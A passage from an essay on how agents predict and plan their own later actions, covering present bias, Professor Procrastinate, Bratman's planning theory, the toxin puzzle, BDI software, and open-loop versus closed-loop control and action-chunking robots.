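| Saturday | Value of going now | Naive chooser's expected value of waiting | Sophisticated chooser's expected value of waiting |
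|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 6.5 (will go on 4): waits | 2.5 (will go on 2): goes |
| 2 | 5 | 6.5 (will go on 4): waits | 4 (will go on 3): would go |
| 3 | 8 | 6.5 (will go on 4): goes | 6.5 (will go on 4): would go |
| 4 | 13 | would have to go | would have to go |

The naive chooser waits for the best film until the third Saturday, then gives in and sees the one worth 8. The sophisticated chooser knows she would give in on the third Saturday. This makes waiting on the second Saturday less attractive, so she would give in then too, which makes waiting on the first less attractive. She therefore uses her coupon at once on the film worth 3. She would commit herself to the last film if she could, because on the first Saturday it is worth 6.5 to her. A resolute chooser, who follows a plan because she adopted it, would also wait for that film.

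The damage depends on her also predicting accurately on later dates. If she were going to be naive from the second Saturday onwards, and knew this on the first, she would expect to end up seeing the film worth 8. That is worth 4 to her now, more than the 3 from going at once, so she would wait. She goes at once because she correctly expects that, if she waited, she would be sophisticated next week and go then.

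O'Donoghue and Rabin judge these outcomes from a long-run point of view that weights every date equally. By that standard, a sophisticated chooser always does at least as well as a naive one when costs are immediate. When rewards are immediate, neither type always does better. For example, a sophisticated chooser may act early to avoid a later temptation that offers a large pleasure followed by an even larger cost. Even a small present bias can severely harm naive choosers when costs are immediate and sophisticated choosers when rewards are immediate.

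Sophistication can also make someone act earlier than a person with no self-control problem. In another of their examples, a student must write a paper on Friday night, Saturday or Sunday. The paper will be worth 12 if she writes it on Friday and 18 on either other day. The televised sport she would miss is worth 3 on Friday, 8 on Saturday and 13 on Sunday. Saturday is best in the long run, with a net value of 10. But on Saturday she would count the delayed reward at only half, or 9, so writing would be worth 9 − 8 = 1, and waiting until Sunday would be worth half of 18 − 13, or 2.5. On Friday she foresees that she would wait until Sunday. Writing on Friday is worth 6 − 3 = 3 to her, more than the 2.5 she expects from waiting, so she writes a worse paper that night.

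These cases count against the claim that predicting one's later choices always helps, but they don't show that a planner can ignore those choices without making a mistake. The naive film-goer compares the film she could see now with a later one that she won't in fact wait for. This error helps her because it counteracts her impatience, but when she has a report to write, the same error makes her miss the best film.

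### Professor Procrastinate

Philosophers have a moral version of this dispute. In *Oughts, Options, and Actualism* (1986), Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter describe Professor Procrastinate, whom an editor invites to review a book. He is the best person to review it and has time, so the best thing he can do is accept and write the review. But if he accepted, he would never write it, only because he would keep choosing to put it off. That would be worse than declining and letting someone less expert write the review.

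Actualists say that he ought to decline, because what he ought to do now depends on what he would actually do later. Possibilists say that he ought to accept, because accepting is part of the best course he can complete. Jackson and Pargetter are actualists. They agree that he ought to accept *and write*, but deny that he therefore ought to accept. Many philosophers find this hard to believe, since it means that someone can have a duty to do two things together without having a duty to do the first. Their view resembles Levi's claim that choosing a strategy differs from choosing its steps.

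Both views have awkward consequences. If Procrastinate takes the possibilist's advice, he brings about the worst result, in which the book gets no review. The actualist seems to let him escape a duty through laziness, when a more diligent colleague would still be bound by it. White quotes David Enoch's example of a person who hears that he ought to save a drowning child and answers "but I'm not gonna", which is no excuse.

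White separates two claims that the drowning child case might seem to support. The first is that what a person ought to do never depends on what she would be willing to do at any time. The second, narrower claim is that it doesn't depend on what she is willing to do *now*. The second is enough to reject the bystander's excuse, and it still lets Procrastinate plan around an unwillingness he expects to have next month. The moral claim then has the same limit as the crowding-out thesis.

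Actualists and possibilists argue mainly about what an agent should do given the facts, whether or not the agent knows them. White asks what an agent should do given what it can predict, and considers a view from Jackson's later work that it should choose the act with the highest expected value. Suppose accepting and writing a review is worth 10, declining is worth 6, and accepting but not writing it is worth 0. If Procrastinate's chance of writing the review after accepting is *p*, accepting has an expected value of 10*p*, so he should accept only if *p* is above 0.6.

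Expecting to fail doesn't always justify not trying. White describes Green, who has committed a serious crime and stands outside a police station, fairly sure that if he went in he would leave without confessing. Confessing matters so much, and a failed attempt would do so little harm, that he may still have good reason to go in. Procrastinate has to be more careful because a failed attempt deprives someone else of a review.

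### Coping with a failure and taking advantage of it

Marušić objects to such calculations. He thinks that a person who predicts from evidence what she will do, when it is up to her, treats a question she should decide as one she can only investigate. He calls this "epistemic evasion". White replies that the woman who expects to be cruel on the phone denies only that a resolution made before the call would settle what she says, not that she would be choosing her words or would be to blame for them. White agrees that being unable to settle this in advance is a fault in her, but thinks she has to deal with it.

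White thinks some people use self-prediction as an excuse. In one of his examples, Pierre has promised to keep a friend's embarrassing secret. Pierre is bad at keeping secrets and will almost certainly reveal this one eventually, so he decides to tell it now, while it will amuse some people he wants to impress. In another, White imagines being on a strict diet that he expects to abandon and reasoning that he may as well have the extra-cheese pizza at lunch. On the expected-value view, both arguments could be sound. White thinks both are evasions. He does not think the problem is selfishness, because Pierre's argument would be no better if he told the secret to cheer somebody up.

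Under White's test, a reason for preferring the second-best course to the expected failure counts only if it isn't also a reason for preferring that course to the best one. Sparing her mother's feelings is a reason for the woman to send an email rather than make a cruel call, but not a reason to send an email rather than make a kind call, so it counts. Pierre's wish to impress people is a reason to tell the secret now rather than let it out later for nothing. It doesn't count, because it is also a reason to tell the secret rather than keep it for good, and his duty to his friend already outweighs it in that comparison. White calls this an anti-opportunism constraint because it stops people from treating their own faults as an opportunity.

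By this test, Procrastinate may decline so that the book gets a review. He may not count the gratitude of a colleague who wants the commission as a reason to decline, because it would be just as much a reason if he were going to write the review. Pierre could even tell the secret now if he would otherwise blurt it out later, when it would do his friend far more harm. Whether an act passes the test therefore depends partly on the reason for it.

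The constraint and the expected-value view disagree less often than Pierre's case suggests. Suppose the betrayal is worth −100 and impressing people is worth 1, so telling now is worth −99. If Pierre has even a 2 per cent chance of keeping the secret for good, staying quiet is worth −98, so telling now is also wrong on the expected-value view. The two views disagree when failure is almost certain or the temptation is large. Readers who dislike Pierre's reasoning may doubt that he is so certain to fail. White also admits that the constraint would rule out nothing if all reasons came from a single value, such as total happiness, though he finds that view implausible.

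White is less sure about Patty, who is trying to quit smoking. She keeps a nearly full pack of cigarettes because she will probably start again, and if she did, throwing it away would have wasted $10. The anti-opportunism constraint doesn't forbid this, since saving money doesn't conflict with quitting. White considers a further rule that when people decide whether to do something that helps them succeed, they should ignore or discount what they would lose if they failed. Under this rule, Patty could store an expensive ashtray in case she relapses, but she should throw out the cigarettes.

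White admits that expected value might explain this case without any new rule. If quitting were worth $50,000 to Patty, throwing away the pack would make up for the $10 if it raised her chance of success by 0.02 percentage points. Her mistake may be treating her chance of relapse as fixed when she decides what to do with the pack, although keeping it within reach makes relapse more likely.

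## Plans that settle later actions without a forecast

Professor Procrastinate and the robot at the fork both start by estimating what they will do later. People with plans often skip this step. A woman who has decided to attend a meeting across town tomorrow looks up the buses without first working out how likely she is to go. Michael Bratman built a theory of intention around how such plans guide later thinking, and Bratman, Israel and Pollack (1988), in *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning*, turned it into a design for artificial agents. If the theory is right, an agent can often rely on its later acts simply because it has decided on them.

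### How a plan guides further thinking

On Bratman's account, a plan settles what to do in a way that even a strong wish does not. A woman who wants to attend a meeting but also wants to stay at home and finish a report still has to decide between them. Once she plans to attend, she has decided, and she does not reconsider unless something gives her reason to.

Once she plans to attend the meeting, she has to work out how to get there. She can ignore any option that would keep her away, such as lunch in another town. She can also usually reason on the assumption that she will be at the meeting, for instance when she tells a colleague where to find her.

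Plans can settle an agent's later actions without a forecast only if she could carry out all of them in a world where her beliefs are true. She can leave gaps in a plan, but she must fill them in time to act on it. Bratman and colleagues give the example of someone who plans to buy a book but hasn't chosen between cash and a credit card. A plan to spend all her cash at lunch is compatible with this one, but would conflict with a plan to pay for the book in cash.

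The main benefit of such plans is that the agent has less to work out. Suppose a robot faces ten decisions, with three options at each. If it compares whole courses of action, it has 3¹⁰ = 59,049 to consider. If its plans already settle eight of the decisions, it has only nine courses to compare. Bratman and colleagues stress that thinking takes time, and that the longer an agent thinks, the more likely the world is to change in ways that undermine its assumptions. A sophisticated chooser can avoid listing every course by working backwards, but it still has to determine what it would do at each later point, including points it will never reach.

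### Belief-desire-intention software

In the design of Bratman and colleagues, an agent checks each new option against its existing plans. It fully compares the compatible options and drops an incompatible one without weighing it, unless that option meets an override condition, such as offering a large saving.

Their example is Rosie, a robot that repairs computer equipment. Rosie goes to fix a video display and brings a replacement picture tube. On arrival, it finds that someone has turned the contrast down and nothing else is wrong. Turning the contrast up is so much cheaper than fitting a new tube that Rosie should reconsider its plan. If Rosie instead finds a spare tube of a slightly different kind, it may do better not to compare the two tubes, even if the spare is slightly better, because the comparison would delay its next job. In neither case does Rosie estimate how likely it is to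 do what it has planned.

Rao and Georgeff (1995), in *BDI Agents*, describe working software of this type, which stores beliefs, desires and intentions separately. An intention here is the stored result of the agent's latest deliberation. The program repeats the following cycle:

1. The agent reads any new events and lists the options they open up.
2. It deliberates and selects some of these options.
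3. It adds them to its intentions.
4. If it intends an act that is now due, it performs the act.
5. It takes in any further events from outside.
6. It drops the intentions it has fulfilled and those it can no longer fulfil.

Rao and Georgeff used this approach in OASIS, an air-traffic system then on trial at Sydney airport. One of its agents calculates the best landing order and keeps to it until all the aircraft have landed, or until it believes the next one can't arrive on time. Rao and Georgeff point out that classical decision theory would require the agent to recalculate the whole order whenever the wind changed, even if every aircraft could still meet its landing time. Designers can also choose how firmly an agent commits. A "single-minded" agent gives up an intention only when its beliefs change, while an "open-minded" one also gives it up when its desires change.

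Agents sometimes do better by reconsidering their plans. Cariani, in *Intention Reconsideration in Artificial Agents*, describes experiments in Tileworld, a simulated grid on which an agent earns points by filling holes that keep appearing. Kinny and Georgeff compared agents that reconsidered at every time step with agents that reconsidered only after finishing their plans. Agents that finished their plans first did better when the grid changed slowly, while those that reconsidered constantly did better when it changed very fast. Cariani also notes that a separate filter is pointless unless it uses far fewer resources than deliberating. The argument from limited resources therefore gives an agent no reason to rely on plans if it can work out its later choices using almost no resources.

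### The runner who decides instead of estimating

Marušić and Schwenkler, in *Agency and Evidence*, argue that relying on a forecast of one's own conduct can be a mistake even if the forecast takes no effort. In their version of the marathon case, a runner has an 80 per cent chance of winning a place in the lottery and, if she wins one and nothing outside her control prevents her, an 80 per cent chance of running. She can make her decision to run conditional on getting a place, but she can't sensibly make it conditional on running, because whether she follows through is part of what she is deciding.

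She might change her mind if she twists an ankle before the race, or if she wakes up wanting to stay in bed. Marušić and Schwenkler think her decision can be conditional on the injury but not on the wish to stay in bed, because the injury would give her a reason not to run, while merely wanting to skip the race would not.

Marušić and Schwenkler compare the runner with someone predicting that a politician will enter an election. The politician's decision doesn't depend on the predictor's reasoning, so the prediction needs enough evidence to support it. When the runner concludes "I will run", her reasoning is supposed to make this true, so they argue that the conclusion doesn't need the same evidence. If she decides to run but gives herself an 80 per cent chance of running, she is committed to saying "I will run, though there is a 20 per cent chance that I won't", which they think is incoherent.

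They think she should respond to the difficulty by training hard, and perhaps by watching films about runners in the week before the race. They also accept that the 20 per cent chance of failure prevents her from *knowing* that she will run. Similarly, someone who often makes slips in arithmetic may not know the answer to a long sum, even after doing it correctly.

The argument has a problem when she must choose how to train. Marušić and Schwenkler mention training alone, with a group at a gym, or with the group and a personal trainer. Suppose running the race is worth 1,000 to her.

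| Training | Cost | Chance that she runs | Expected value | Value if she assumes she will run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 0 | 50% | 500 | 1,000 |
| Group | 100 | 80% | 700 | 900 |
| Group and trainer | 400 | 85% | 450 | 600 |

If she takes it as given that she will run, she should train alone, because that is cheapest. Marušić and Schwenkler would reply that the group makes her much better able to run, which is a good reason to join it. But to decide whether the trainer is worth another 300, she needs to know how much each option improves her ability to run, and it is hard to see how she could measure that without something very like a probability. Even if she settles whether to run by deciding, she still needs estimates of her own conduct to choose how to train.

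### Resolute choice and resolutions

Marušić and Schwenkler conclude that people must sometimes be prepared to be resolute. In *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990), Edward McClennen developed a theory of how a rational agent could be resolute. If O'Donoghue and Rabin's film-goer is sophisticated, she uses her coupon on the first Saturday because she foresees that she would give in later. If she is resolute in McClennen's sense, she plans on the first Saturday to wait for the best film, and on the third Saturday, when she would otherwise give in, she waits because that was her plan.

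Naive and sophisticated choosers both treat each Saturday as a new problem in which earlier plans don't count. McClennen rejects this assumption because agents who make it do worse. The resolute chooser sees a film worth 6.5, judged from the first Saturday, instead of one worth 3, and she doesn't have to pay anyone to lock up her coupon. A course handout from MIT OpenCourseWare (2009) raises the worry that such resoluteness leaves the agent too little to do when the time comes, and makes her more like a machine locked into its plan.

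In *Willing, Wanting, Waiting* (2009), Richard Holton starts from evidence that temptation changes people's judgements as well as their desires. By the third Saturday, the film-goer may think that she would do best to go now. For Holton, her resolution consists of two intentions, one to wait for the last film and another not to let anything deflect the first. If she keeps the second intention, she doesn't reopen the question, so she doesn't form the new judgement and can wait without acting against what she thinks best.

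Critics doubt that the second intention would help. *Reconsidering Resolutions* (2016) develops the objection that temptation can undermine it as easily as the first. *Resolution and Resolve* (2023) adds that temptation makes the reasons for giving in so vivid that any extra reasons for the second intention won't be enough. Holton's account can withstand these objections if people find it easier to leave a question closed than to reopen it and answer it correctly. That is a psychological claim, which the logic of intentions can't establish.

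Holton's film-goer does need to predict something about herself, since she has no use for a resolution unless she expects that she may be tempted. But she is predicting her desires and judgements, which she can do without having any credence about whether she will give in.

### Whether a plan gives a reason once preferences have changed

Bratman, in *Toxin, Temptation, and the Stability of Intention*, describes Ann, who likes to read after dinner but can't concentrate if she has more than one beer, as she knows. Before dinner, she prefers to have one beer and read, and she plans to do so. After the first beer, she briefly prefers a second. Nothing compels her to drink it, and her plan hasn't made it taste any worse, so it is hard to see why the plan should count against drinking it. Bales and Handfield (2021) regard such conflicts as a threat to the authority of resolutions in general, because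 the act that looks rational given the agent's present beliefs and desires looks irrational given the agent's resolution. We can't just say that plans create reasons, since anyone could then make a foolish act sensible by planning it.

Bratman answers that a rational agent also considers how things will look once the plan is over. He requires that she would then be glad if she had kept to it and regretful if she had abandoned it. Ann meets this condition, because later in the evening she will be glad of the book. The reply is plausible, but it depends heavily on Ann's later attitude and requires her to predict it.

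Another reply is that Ann may not need to weigh the second beer at all. As Cariani explains, Bratman thinks that an unreflective failure to reconsider a plan is rational if it comes from habits that are reasonable to have. Rosie may be right to fit the tube it brought even when the spare is slightly better, and Ann may be right to stop at one beer without thinking about it. This defense no longer applies if Ann has already reconsidered and prefers the second beer, so she has to fall back on the regret she expects to feel. Some plans also change the merits of the options by leading people to act. If a friend has already bought tickets because of the plan, the agent has a new reason to follow it, but that reason comes from the tickets and the friend.

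### The toxin puzzle

Ann can easily form her plan, but she has difficulty keeping to it. *The Toxin Puzzle* (Kavka, 1983) describes a plan that seems impossible to form. A billionaire offers a woman a toxin that would make her painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. He will pay her a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, she intends to drink it tomorrow afternoon. A reliable brain scanner will check her intention. She doesn't have to drink the toxin to get the money, which would be in her account tomorrow morning, hours before the time for drinking it.

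She would happily be ill for a day to get the million. But by the afternoon she will either have the money or not, and drinking will only make her ill. She can see this before midnight, so it seems she can't sincerely intend to drink. The contract also rules out devices such as hypnosis, or hiring someone to kill her if she doesn't drink. Kavka concludes that people can't intend something just because intending it would benefit them, since reasons for an act constrain intentions much as evidence constrains beliefs.

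David Gauthier holds that she can carry out such a commitment rationally. In a passage that Mintoff quotes in *How Can Intentions Make Actions Rational*, he says that keeping a commitment is rational if the agent expects her life to go better by keeping it than if she had made no commitment. By this test she should drink, because a million dollars and a day's illness are better than neither, and if she accepts this before midnight, she can intend to drink. Kavka's point still applies in the afternoon, because she can then keep the money and stay well. Bratman's condition supports Kavka, since she would regret drinking the toxin and so, unlike Ann, has no reason to keep to the plan.

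If Kavka and Bratman are right, a decision can settle a later act only when the agent doesn't expect her reasons for the act to disappear. She therefore needs some view of her later situation, at least of the reasons she will see then. This is usually easy. Someone who buys a train ticket on Monday plans to travel on Friday for the same reasons that will lead her to go, whereas the billionaire in Kavka's puzzle pays only for the intention.

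### Whether relying on a plan presupposes a prediction

An agent that counts on its plan seems to assume that it will follow the plan. The robot at the fork had planned to top up its battery at the dock. South is worth 7 if it tops up and 4 if it presses on, while north is worth 6. Compared with going north, relying on the plan gains 1 if the robot follows it and loses 2 if it doesn't, so going south pays only if the robot follows its plan more than two thirds of the time. In general, if relying on a plan gains *G* when the agent follows it and loses *L* when it doesn't, the chance *p* of following it must satisfy

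*p* > *L* / (*G* + *L*)

The robot kept going on seven of its last ten trips, so it would be wrong to rely on its plan, however firmly the robot had adopted it.

Bratman can reply by distinguishing belief from acceptance, where accepting something means taking it as given for a particular purpose. When the marathon runner draws up her training timetable, she can take it as given that she will run without believing that she will. The difference matters when she books a hotel. Suppose she already has a place in the race, a refundable room costs $150, and she would cancel the room if she decided not to run.

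| Price of a non-refundable room | Saved if she runs | Lost if she doesn't | Chance of running needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | $50 | $100 | 67% |
| $130 | $20 | $130 | 87% |

With an 80 per cent chance of running, she should take the $100 room and refuse the $130 one. Assuming that she will run saves her the calculation and gives the right answer for the $100 room, but the wrong one for the $130 room. If she believed without reservation that she would run, she would take either discount, but if she only accepts it for the purposes of her timetable, she can stop accepting it when a mistake would be expensive. Marušić and Schwenkler, who hold that she can believe she will run without adequate evidence, therefore need to explain why she shouldn't book the $130 room on the strength of that belief.

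Acceptance doesn't remove the need for prediction altogether, because she still has to know when to stop accepting that she will run. For that she needs a rough idea of how reliable she is, or at least a habit of checking when she has much more to lose than to gain. That check could take as little effort as Rosie's rule for overriding its filter. She would then need a forecast for only a few risky decisions.

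The beliefs that an intention requires are also quite weak. In their earlier logic, Rao and Georgeff require an agent to believe that an intended act is open to it, but not that it will perform the act. They later describe a common requirement that an agent's beliefs and intentions be consistent but not complete. Under this requirement, the runner may intend to run without believing that she will, but not while believing it inevitable that she won't. Hinchman argues for a stronger requirement in *Narrative and the Stability of Intention*. He holds that committing to a later act involves expecting that one's later self will be "swept along" by a story that makes sense of what one is doing. If he is right, the runner can't intend to run without some expectation about herself, though she could form it in making the decision instead of consulting it beforehand as a forecast.

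The objection therefore succeeds against anyone who thinks that a decision alone entitles an agent to count on its later acts. The agent must be reliable enough for what is at stake, but this doesn't mean it must represent its own reliability. In the basic cycle of belief-desire-intention software, the program performs each intended act when it is due, so a designer can make the agent reliable without giving it any beliefs about its reliability. The runner has no such mechanism, and neither does a language-model agent whose plan is only a sentence it wrote earlier, unless its training or the surrounding software makes it act on that sentence.

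## How plans, policies and replanning handle new information

An agent that reliably carries out its plans can still plan badly if it will learn something on the way. For example, a robot may have to decide whether to head for a pair of lifts before it can find out which one is working. The question is whether it can evaluate the trip without predicting how it will respond to what it finds.

### Three ways to plan

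Control engineers distinguish planners by what they search through. Let *x*ₖ be the state of the world at step *k*, *a*ₖ the agent's action, *r* the reward for the step, and *I*ₖ everything the agent has observed by step *k*.

An open-loop plan is a sequence of actions fixed in advance, whatever the agent observes on the way. For a task of *N* steps, the best one solves

maximise E[Σ *r*(*x*ₖ, *a*ₖ)] over sequences *a*₀, …, *a*_(*N*−1)

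In a closed-loop policy, later actions depend on what the agent has observed by then. The planner searches through rules μₖ, each of which turns the observations so far into an action:

maximise E[Σ *r*(*x*ₖ, μₖ(*I*ₖ))] over rules μ₀, …, μ_(*N*−1)

An agent that uses receding-horizon replanning makes a plan several steps long, carries out its first part, then plans afresh. In a common version, each of these plans is a fixed sequence of *H* actions. At every step *k* the agent solves

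maximise E[*r*(*x*ₖ, *a*ₖ) + … + *r*(*x*_(*k*+*H*−1), *a*_(*k*+*H*−1)) | *I*ₖ] over sequences *a*ₖ, …, *a*_(*k*+*H*−1)

and performs only *a*ₖ.

Engineers often settle for fixed sequences of actions because there are far fewer of them than policies. If an agent has two possible actions at each of ten steps, and sees one of two signals between steps, it has 1,024 sequences to choose from but 2¹⁰²³ policies. Even if it works backwards from the last step, it must find the best action for each of 1,023 possible signal histories.

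### Two doors and a light

Suppose an agent can take 6 now or enter a room with two doors, one of which hides a prize of 10. Each door is equally likely to hide it, and the agent may open only one. Once the agent is inside, a light will show which door is the right one.

The sequence "enter, then open the left door" is worth ½ × 10 + ½ × 0 = 5, and so is the sequence with the right door. The policy "enter, then open the door that the light shows" is worth 10.

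| Planner | Value it gives to entering | What it does | What it would get by entering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes a fixed plan and follows it | 5 | takes the 6 | 5 |
| Chooses a closed-loop policy | 10 | enters | 10 |
| Replans, but scores only fixed sequences | 5 | takes the 6 | 10 |

The replanner in the last row makes an avoidable mistake by not entering. If it had entered, it would have seen the light, replanned and opened the correct door. Its model of the doors, the prize and the light is accurate, and its figure of 5 would be correct for an agent that ignored the light. It is wrong about its own future actions, because it scores each sequence as if it would carry that sequence out, when in fact it will replan. A longer horizon wouldn't help, since its sequences already reach the end of the task.

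O'Donoghue and Rabin's naive chooser also wrongly assumes that she will follow her present plan. She puts off her report because she overestimates how well she will act later. The replanner makes the opposite mistake and turns down an opportunity.

The general reason why a closed-loop policy is worth at least as much as a fixed plan is a simple inequality. Early (1970), in *Stochastic Optimal Control*, used it, in terms of costs, to prove that the best control with feedback does at least as well as the best control fixed in advance. If *y* is what the agent will observe and *a* its later action, then

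E[max over *a* of E(*U* | *a*, *y*)] ≥ max over *a* of E(*U* | *a*)

On the left side, the agent sees *y* before it picks *a*, and on the right side it picks *a* first. In the room example, the left side is ½ × 10 + ½ × 10 = 10 and the right side is 5, so the value of the light is 10 − 5 = 5.

### How good replanning is

A replanner can't do worse on average than the best fixed plan, provided that its model is correct, it averages over everything that might happen, and it always plans to the same final step. *Introduction to Approximate DP and Model Predictive Control* (2009), a set of lecture notes, states this result and refers to a textbook by the control theorist Dimitri Bertsekas for the proof. The idea is as follows:

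1. At the start, the agent finds the best fixed sequence and performs its first action.
2. It then observes something new.
3. It could still carry out the rest of the old sequence, so the best new sequence is worth at least as much, given what it now knows.
4. The same holds at every later step, so on average the agent gets at least what the original sequence was worth.

In the two-door problem, the replanner gets 6, the same as the best fixed plan. If the sure reward were 4 instead, both agents would enter, but the replanner would get 10 while the agent with a fixed plan would average 5.

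The lecture notes describe the guarantee as unexciting, because fixed plans are often very bad when there are disturbances. The guarantee also doesn't limit how far a replanner can fall short of the optimum. With 100 doors instead of two, any fixed sequence that enters the room is worth 0.1 on average. The replanner would then take a sure 0.2, although it could have entered and used the light to get 10.

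A certainty-equivalent controller, a kind of replanner that needs less computation, doesn't have even this guarantee. It replaces each unknown future disturbance with a typical value, such as the average. Course solutions from MIT include a problem in which it does worse than a fixed plan. For example, a drone might need to finish as near as possible to its starting point after two gusts of wind. Each gust is equally likely to push it 0.5 metres east and 0.71 metres north or 0.5 metres west and 0.71 metres south. The drone can correct only its east–west position.

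The best fixed plan is to do nothing. Half the time the gusts cancel and the drone ends where it started, and otherwise it ends 1.73 metres away, so the average distance is 0.87 metres. After the first gust, the certainty-equivalent controller assumes the second will be zero, so it moves the drone back by half a metre. If the second gust is in the opposite direction to the first, the drone overshoots and ends 0.5 metres away. If it is in the same direction, the drone ends 1.5 metres away, so the average is 1 metre. A replanner that considered both possible gusts would not have moved the drone.

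When disturbances are small, such shortcuts can work very well. *Introduction to Approximate DP and Model Predictive Control* notes that certainty-equivalent control is optimal for linear systems with quadratic costs. *On the Feedback Law in Stochastic Optimal Nonlinear Control* (2020) gives a related result for nonlinear systems. If an agent repeatedly solves a noise-free version of the problem, each time over the time remaining, its result differs from the true optimum by order ε⁴, where ε measures the size of the noise. Halving a small ε therefore reduces the error bound about sixteenfold. The two-door problem is different because the agent's uncertainty is large and its first action determines whether it will learn anything.

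### Acting in order to learn

Bar-Shalom and Tse (1976), in *Caution, Probing, and the Value of Information*, distinguish control that uses only past measurements from control that also anticipates future ones. They credit Feldbaum, Aoki and Dreyfus with showing by examples how much anticipation can improve performance. Stuart Dreyfus's *Dynamic Programming and the Calculus of Variations* (1965) applies dynamic programming, which solves such problems backwards from the last decision, to stochastic problems and to adaptive ones, in which the controller learns about the system as it goes.

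Bar-Shalom and Tse tested several methods on a system that a controller must keep near zero for two periods. In the most revealing case, the system changes as follows:

next *x* = 0.7*x* + *bu* + 3.5 + noise

The controller chooses the push *u*, but the effect of a push, *b*, is unknown. The controller's estimate of *b* averages zero, so it can't predict whether pushing will raise or lower *x*. A replanner that ignores future measurements calculates no benefit from pushing, so it sets *u* to zero and learns nothing about *b*. It therefore does the same in the next period, and its average loss is 24.10. With the best first push, 1.67, the controller learns about *b* in time to use the information, and the average loss falls to 17.60.

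The replanner did much better in the other six cases. It had some reason to push anyway, so it learned about *b* by accident, and its cost was within 0.5 per cent of the optimum in five cases and within 5 per cent in the sixth. Bar-Shalom and Tse's own method, which approximates the value of future measurements, had a cost of 18.70 in the difficult case but did worse than the simple replanner in the other six. An agent may therefore lose more by anticipating its later learning badly than by ignoring it. Bar-Shalom and Tse thought the replanner also benefited because the problem was short.

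A method called rollout can remove the replanner's blind spot without a search through every policy. The agent starts with a simple rule, called a base policy, and scores each current action by assuming that it will follow this rule afterwards. It does the same at the next step, so the assumption may turn out to be false. *Introduction to Approximate DP and Model Predictive Control* proves that the agent still does at least as well as the base policy. In the two-door problem, entering is worth 10 if the base policy is "open the door that the light shows", but only 5 if it is "open the left door", in which case the agent takes the 6 again.

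### Why the path taken differs from the path planned

Model predictive control, a standard engineering method, is receding-horizon replanning with an explicit model of the system. It often uses certainty-equivalent forecasts as well. The controller's successive plans usually differ from the path the system takes, partly because the controller revises its plan when disturbances or model errors leave the system in a different state than predicted.

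The paths can differ even with a perfect model and no disturbances, because each new plan reaches one step further than the last. Suppose a robot plans three days at a time. It assigns a penalty of 1 to cleaning its air filter today, reduced by a tenth for each day of delay, and a penalty of 2 if the filter is still dirty when the three days end. The penalty for cleaning is 1 today, 0.9 tomorrow and 0.81 on the third day, so the robot plans to clean the filter on the third day. Each morning, its new plan covers a new third day and moves the cleaning to that day, so the robot never cleans the filter.

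Strotz's constant discounting, which the robot uses, keeps plans stable only if the end of the plan stays fixed. If the robot had to finish by a fixed day, it would clean the filter on that day. The guarantee that replanning is at least as good as a fixed plan also fails here because the end of the plan moves. Looking further ahead is not always a remedy. *Introduction to Approximate DP and Model Predictive Control* cites an example by Bertsekas in which a longer horizon makes a controller perform worse.

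### Whether a policy is a prediction

The policy "open the door that the light shows" could be an instruction the agent chooses before it enters, or a forecast of what it will do inside. Engineers build controllers that fit each description. One kind works out a rule for every situation at the start, stores it, and looks up its actions later. Another stores nothing and solves a new problem at each step. If both have the same model and aims, and enough time to compute, they act identically. The first has already chosen its later responses, while the second has to assume something about what its later calculations will produce.

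The difference matters when something can come between the plan and the act, as the delivery robot's habit of pressing on did. If a similar habit makes the agent open the left door, whatever the light shows, with probability *q*, entering is worth

10(1 − *q*) + 5*q* = 10 − 5*q*

which is more than 6 only if *q* is below 0.8. If the agent always follows the habit, entering is worth 5, the replanner's figure. An agent that values entering at 10 has assumed that *q* is zero. A programmer can make this true by having the machine execute a stored rule. Otherwise the agent needs some estimate of *q*, and on Levi's account of options the policy is not yet something it can choose.

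Varaiya and Wets (1988), in *Stochastic Dynamic Optimization Approaches and Computation*, identify when a planner has to represent its later response explicitly. In many two-stage problems, only the first decision matters in practice, and the planner needs to know how much the best later response is worth but need not write out the rule for it. But if the first decision affects what the planner will observe, the planner can't, in general, find the best first decision without describing explicitly how the later decision will depend on the observation.

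Entering the room is a decision of this kind, because the agent sees the light only if it enters. The agent has to represent what it would do after seeing each signal. This representation is a rule for what to do, and it becomes a self-prediction only if the agent also assumes it will follow the rule.

### Robots that act in blocks

Many robots now combine fixed sequences with replanning. A large neural network takes in camera images and an instruction, then produces a block of motor commands called an action chunk. The robot executes part of the block before requesting another. In the experiments in *Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies* (Black, Galliker and Levine, 2025), each block had 50 actions of 20 milliseconds each, or one second in total. A standard robot carries out 25 of them, then pauses while the network computes the next block.

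If the robot keeps moving during the computation, the two blocks may not fit together. Black and colleagues describe an arm that is about to pass above an obstacle when the network starts computing a new plan, which goes below it. By the time the new plan is ready, seven steps later, the arm is already on its way over the obstacle, so switching plans makes it jerk violently. Averaging the two plans reduces the jerk but produces poor movements, because the average of two good routes may not be good itself.

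Black and colleagues' method, real-time chunking, makes the new plan start from what the robot will have done by the time the plan is ready:

1. While the robot executes the current block, the network starts on the next one, using the latest camera images.
2. The program estimates how many steps this will take from the longest of its recent delays.
3. It fixes that many actions at the start of the new block to the values that the robot is already committed to executing.
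4. It pulls the next actions towards the old plan, with a strength that falls the further ahead they are, and leaves the last ones free.
5. The robot switches to the new block as soon as it is ready.

The fixed actions are an explicit and unusually safe self-prediction, because the robot will execute them before the new plan can take effect. They also resemble the settled plans in Bratman's theory, which an agent takes as given while it plans the rest. For later actions, the program still uses the old plan as a guide but gives it less and less weight.

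On six tasks with real two-armed robots, including lighting a candle with a match and folding shirts, added delays of 100 and 200 milliseconds did not slow robots that used real-time chunking. Robots that paused between blocks became steadily slower as the delay grew. Two methods that averaged overlapping plans made the arms shake so much at these delays that a safety mechanism stopped them. Real-time chunking completed tasks sooner than the pausing method even after Black and colleagues subtracted the time spent pausing, which suggests that its movements were also better.

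In simulated tasks such as throwing and catching, real-time chunking always did better when it replanned more often. Frequent replanning is less useful if each new plan may contradict the last, so robots have had to trade off consistency against reaction speed. The method adds computing time, taking about 97 milliseconds per block compared with 76. *Real-Time Robot Execution with Masked Action Chunking* (2026) argues that this delay may harm performance, and proposes training the network in advance to handle delays instead.

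### Actions already on their way

A planner has to keep track of its own recent commands whenever they take time to have an effect. Bertsekas's general rule, in lecture slides from Bertsekas (2024), in *Topics in Reinforcement Learning*, is that the state a planner uses must contain all the information that is useful for control. If commands take effect *d* steps late, the position of the robot is not enough, and the state has to be

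(*x*ₖ, *a*_(*k*−*d*), …, *a*_(*k*−1))

where the actions listed are those the robot has sent but not yet carried out.

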